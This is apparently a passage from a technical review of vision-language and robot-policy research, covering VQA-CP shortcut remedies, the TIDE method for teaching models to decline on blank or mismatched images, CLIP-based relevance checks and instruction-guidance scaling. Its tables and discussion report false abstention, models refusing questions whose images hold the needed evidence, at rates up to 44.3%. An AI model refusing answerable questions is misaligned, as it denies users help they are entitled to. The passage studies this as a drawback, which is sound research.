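| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
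|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The choice of region made no real difference. The researchers then tried a penalty that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. It gave 48.9% accuracy when applied to 1% of the training data. All these methods lowered accuracy on the training data by at least six points, and HINT and SCR lowered accuracy on an ordinary test from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model less likely to give the usual answers.

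*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) argues more broadly that almost all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP were designed to do well on its particular test set. It calls this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The random regions suggest a useful control for any remedy, which is to repeat the training with the supposedly helpful information scrambled. If the score rises just as much, that information didn't cause the improvement.

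### A vision-only branch for robots

Lian and colleagues train a robot policy alongside a vision-only version of it. Their method, LangForce, adds 64 tokens to the input, and the part of the policy that produces movements receives only the hidden states of those tokens. In the vision-only branch, the tokens come before the instruction and can use only the image. In the full branch, they come after the instruction and can use both. Both branches learn to predict the recorded movement, and a further term lowers the loss when the vision-only branch makes the words of the instruction more probable. Only the full branch runs on the robot, so the extra computation is limited to training.

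In practice, the additional term trains the model to guess the instruction from the scene. Lian and colleagues describe it as rewarding movements that explain the instruction, but that is doubtful because the tokens in the vision-only branch depend on the image alone and can't carry information about the instruction that the image lacks. The term also subtracts a baseline, but training treats the baseline as a constant. The term might still help by preserving the model's ability to handle language, which standard fine-tuning had damaged.

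Whatever the mechanism, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on four simulated tasks, and the extra tokens alone accounted for only 2.3 points of the gain. On 24 other simulated tasks, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. With a real arm and four kinds of vegetable, successful trials rose from 71 to 97 out of 120. Success can also rise because the arm moves more accurately, so a swap test would give better evidence that the policy follows its instructions more closely.

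### Teaching a model to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* changes both the loss and the examples. Its two-stage method, TIDE, is meant to stop models from answering questions when the image is blank or wrong.

The first stage teaches the model to match questions with images. For each question, the model receives the right image and four wrong ones, and computes a similarity score *s* between the question and each image. The loss is

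−log [exp(s₀/0.2) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/0.2)],

where s₀ is the score of the right image and the sum covers all five. If the model gives every image the same score, the loss is log 5. It falls as the right image's score rises above the others. This stage uses no answers and changes only the projector, the component that passes image features to the language model.

The second stage pairs each question with four images in turn: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one of a different kind. This turns the 3,000 training questions into 12,000 examples. The model learns to answer when given the right image and to decline for the other three. This stage changes only a small set of added weights in the language model.

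The paper proves that adding a contrast between right and wrong images to the standard loss rules out a model that ignores the image, provided the image adds some information about the answer. But the contrast in the theorem compares how probable the correct answer is with each image, whereas the one used in the first stage of the main experiments compares each image with the question. When the researchers trained the model with the theorem's contrast, it gave nearly as many unsupported answers as before.

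The test of the two-stage method used 1,000 new questions, each with the same four kinds of image. GPT-5.5 used a caption of the image the model had received to judge whether the response treated a blank or wrong image as valid. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate of such responses ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after. The true rates are probably lower, because GPT-5.5 judged more answers to be unsupported than people did.

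The improvement depended on the kind of image. The table gives averages over four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image and response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, model answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind, model answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind, model answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image, model declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

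The third row may be the most worrying in a hospital, where the wrong image would usually be another patient's scan. The last row shows the main drawback, false abstention, in which the model declines to answer even though the input contains the evidence it needs. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, which differed only in their random seed. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, it reached 44.3%, and accuracy on the right images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

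The runs with the fewest unsupported answers tended to have the most false abstention, so much of the variation is in how readily a model declines to answer. A developer can adjust this after training by making the first token of a refusal less probable. In one run, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers from 6.0% to 10.3%.

### Which ingredient mattered

To find out why the method worked, the researchers repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different examples.

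| Training examples | Unsupported answers | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Right images and unanswerable questions about them | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Right and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Right images and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| All four kinds, wrong images chosen at random | 5.8% | 24.0% |

The model needed training examples in which the image was the reason to refuse, not just examples of refusing. When the only such images were blank, the model learned only to recognise blank images. Choosing wrong images that closely resembled the right ones made no clear difference.

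The first stage seems to have contributed little. The second stage alone reached 6.1%, and the paper reports that running the first stage beforehand did not change the result. On its own, the first stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's unsupported answers from 45.0% to 72.6%. The improvement therefore came from the new examples, which the theorem does not cover.

TIDE also did little to improve answers about the right image. Accuracy across the four Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs ranged from 45.7% to 52.6%, compared with 47.0% before training, and did not clearly improve on HallusionBench's yes/no questions. The model learned to check whether an image suits the question, which is easier than working out the answer from the image.

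### Withholding unsupported answers

A separate program can make the same check without retraining. Miah and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare the question with small patches of the image. At each of CLIP's layers, their method averages the similarity of the ten best-matching patches. It then combines the final similarity between the whole image and the question with three measures of how the patch similarity changes across the layers. If the combined score is too low, the system withholds the answer.

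On a test in which a quarter of the inputs had the right image, this check classified 83.5% of inputs correctly as related, unrelated or blank. It accepted one in ten of the invalid inputs, or 7.5% of all inputs. The remaining errors make up 9% of all inputs. If all of these were inputs with the right image, the check withheld 36% of the answers it should have released. The true figure is probably close to that, because the check rarely missed a blank image.

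A larger version, which also queries the vision-language model about whether the image is relevant, classified up to 88.4% of inputs correctly and took only about 6% longer than the model alone. The CLIP score did no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from another one. Even a perfect relevance check would not show whether the model uses the image.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares its trained model with several such checks. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a check based on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, matched the trained model's 6.0% rate of unsupported answers and had a slightly lower rate of false abstention (25.8% against 29.2%). But the trained model correctly answered 45.4% of questions about the right image, compared with 38.4% for the original model with the check. Training can improve answers as well as prevent them, while a check can only discard them.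 Telling the model to decline when the image was unsuitable gave 7.0% unsupported answers and 38.0% false abstention.

### Strengthening the instruction at run time

For a robot policy, a developer can increase the effect of the instruction instead. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, run the policy with and without the instruction and use the difference. If *s*(instruction) and *s*(none) are the two sets of scores for possible movements, the policy acts on

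s(none) + γ [s(instruction) − s(none)],

where γ is greater than 1. If the scene favours one movement by 3 points and the instruction shifts the balance by 2 points towards another, the policy makes the first movement. With γ = 2, the shift becomes 4 points and the policy makes the second.

Success usually rose when some words of the instruction were replaced, but π0's success with blank instructions also rose, from 25.2% to 63.4%, which doesn't fit the explanation. With a blank instruction, the difference in brackets is zero, so the formula should change nothing. Something else must have changed, so the other gains may not come from stronger use of the instruction either. On tasks that combined familiar objects in new ways, π0.5's average success fell slightly, from 49.7% to 48.0%.

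*Same Scene, Different Task* tested a related method from Fang and colleagues on its cubes and plates. The method raised π0.5's success on unrecorded combinations to 66.5%, compared with 46.3% for the best standard fine-tuning, but the other two policies stayed below 7%. Strengthening an instruction helps only if the policy has already learned the right response to it. In the pathway experiments with π0.5, strengthening the instruction mostly reinforced a memorised movement.
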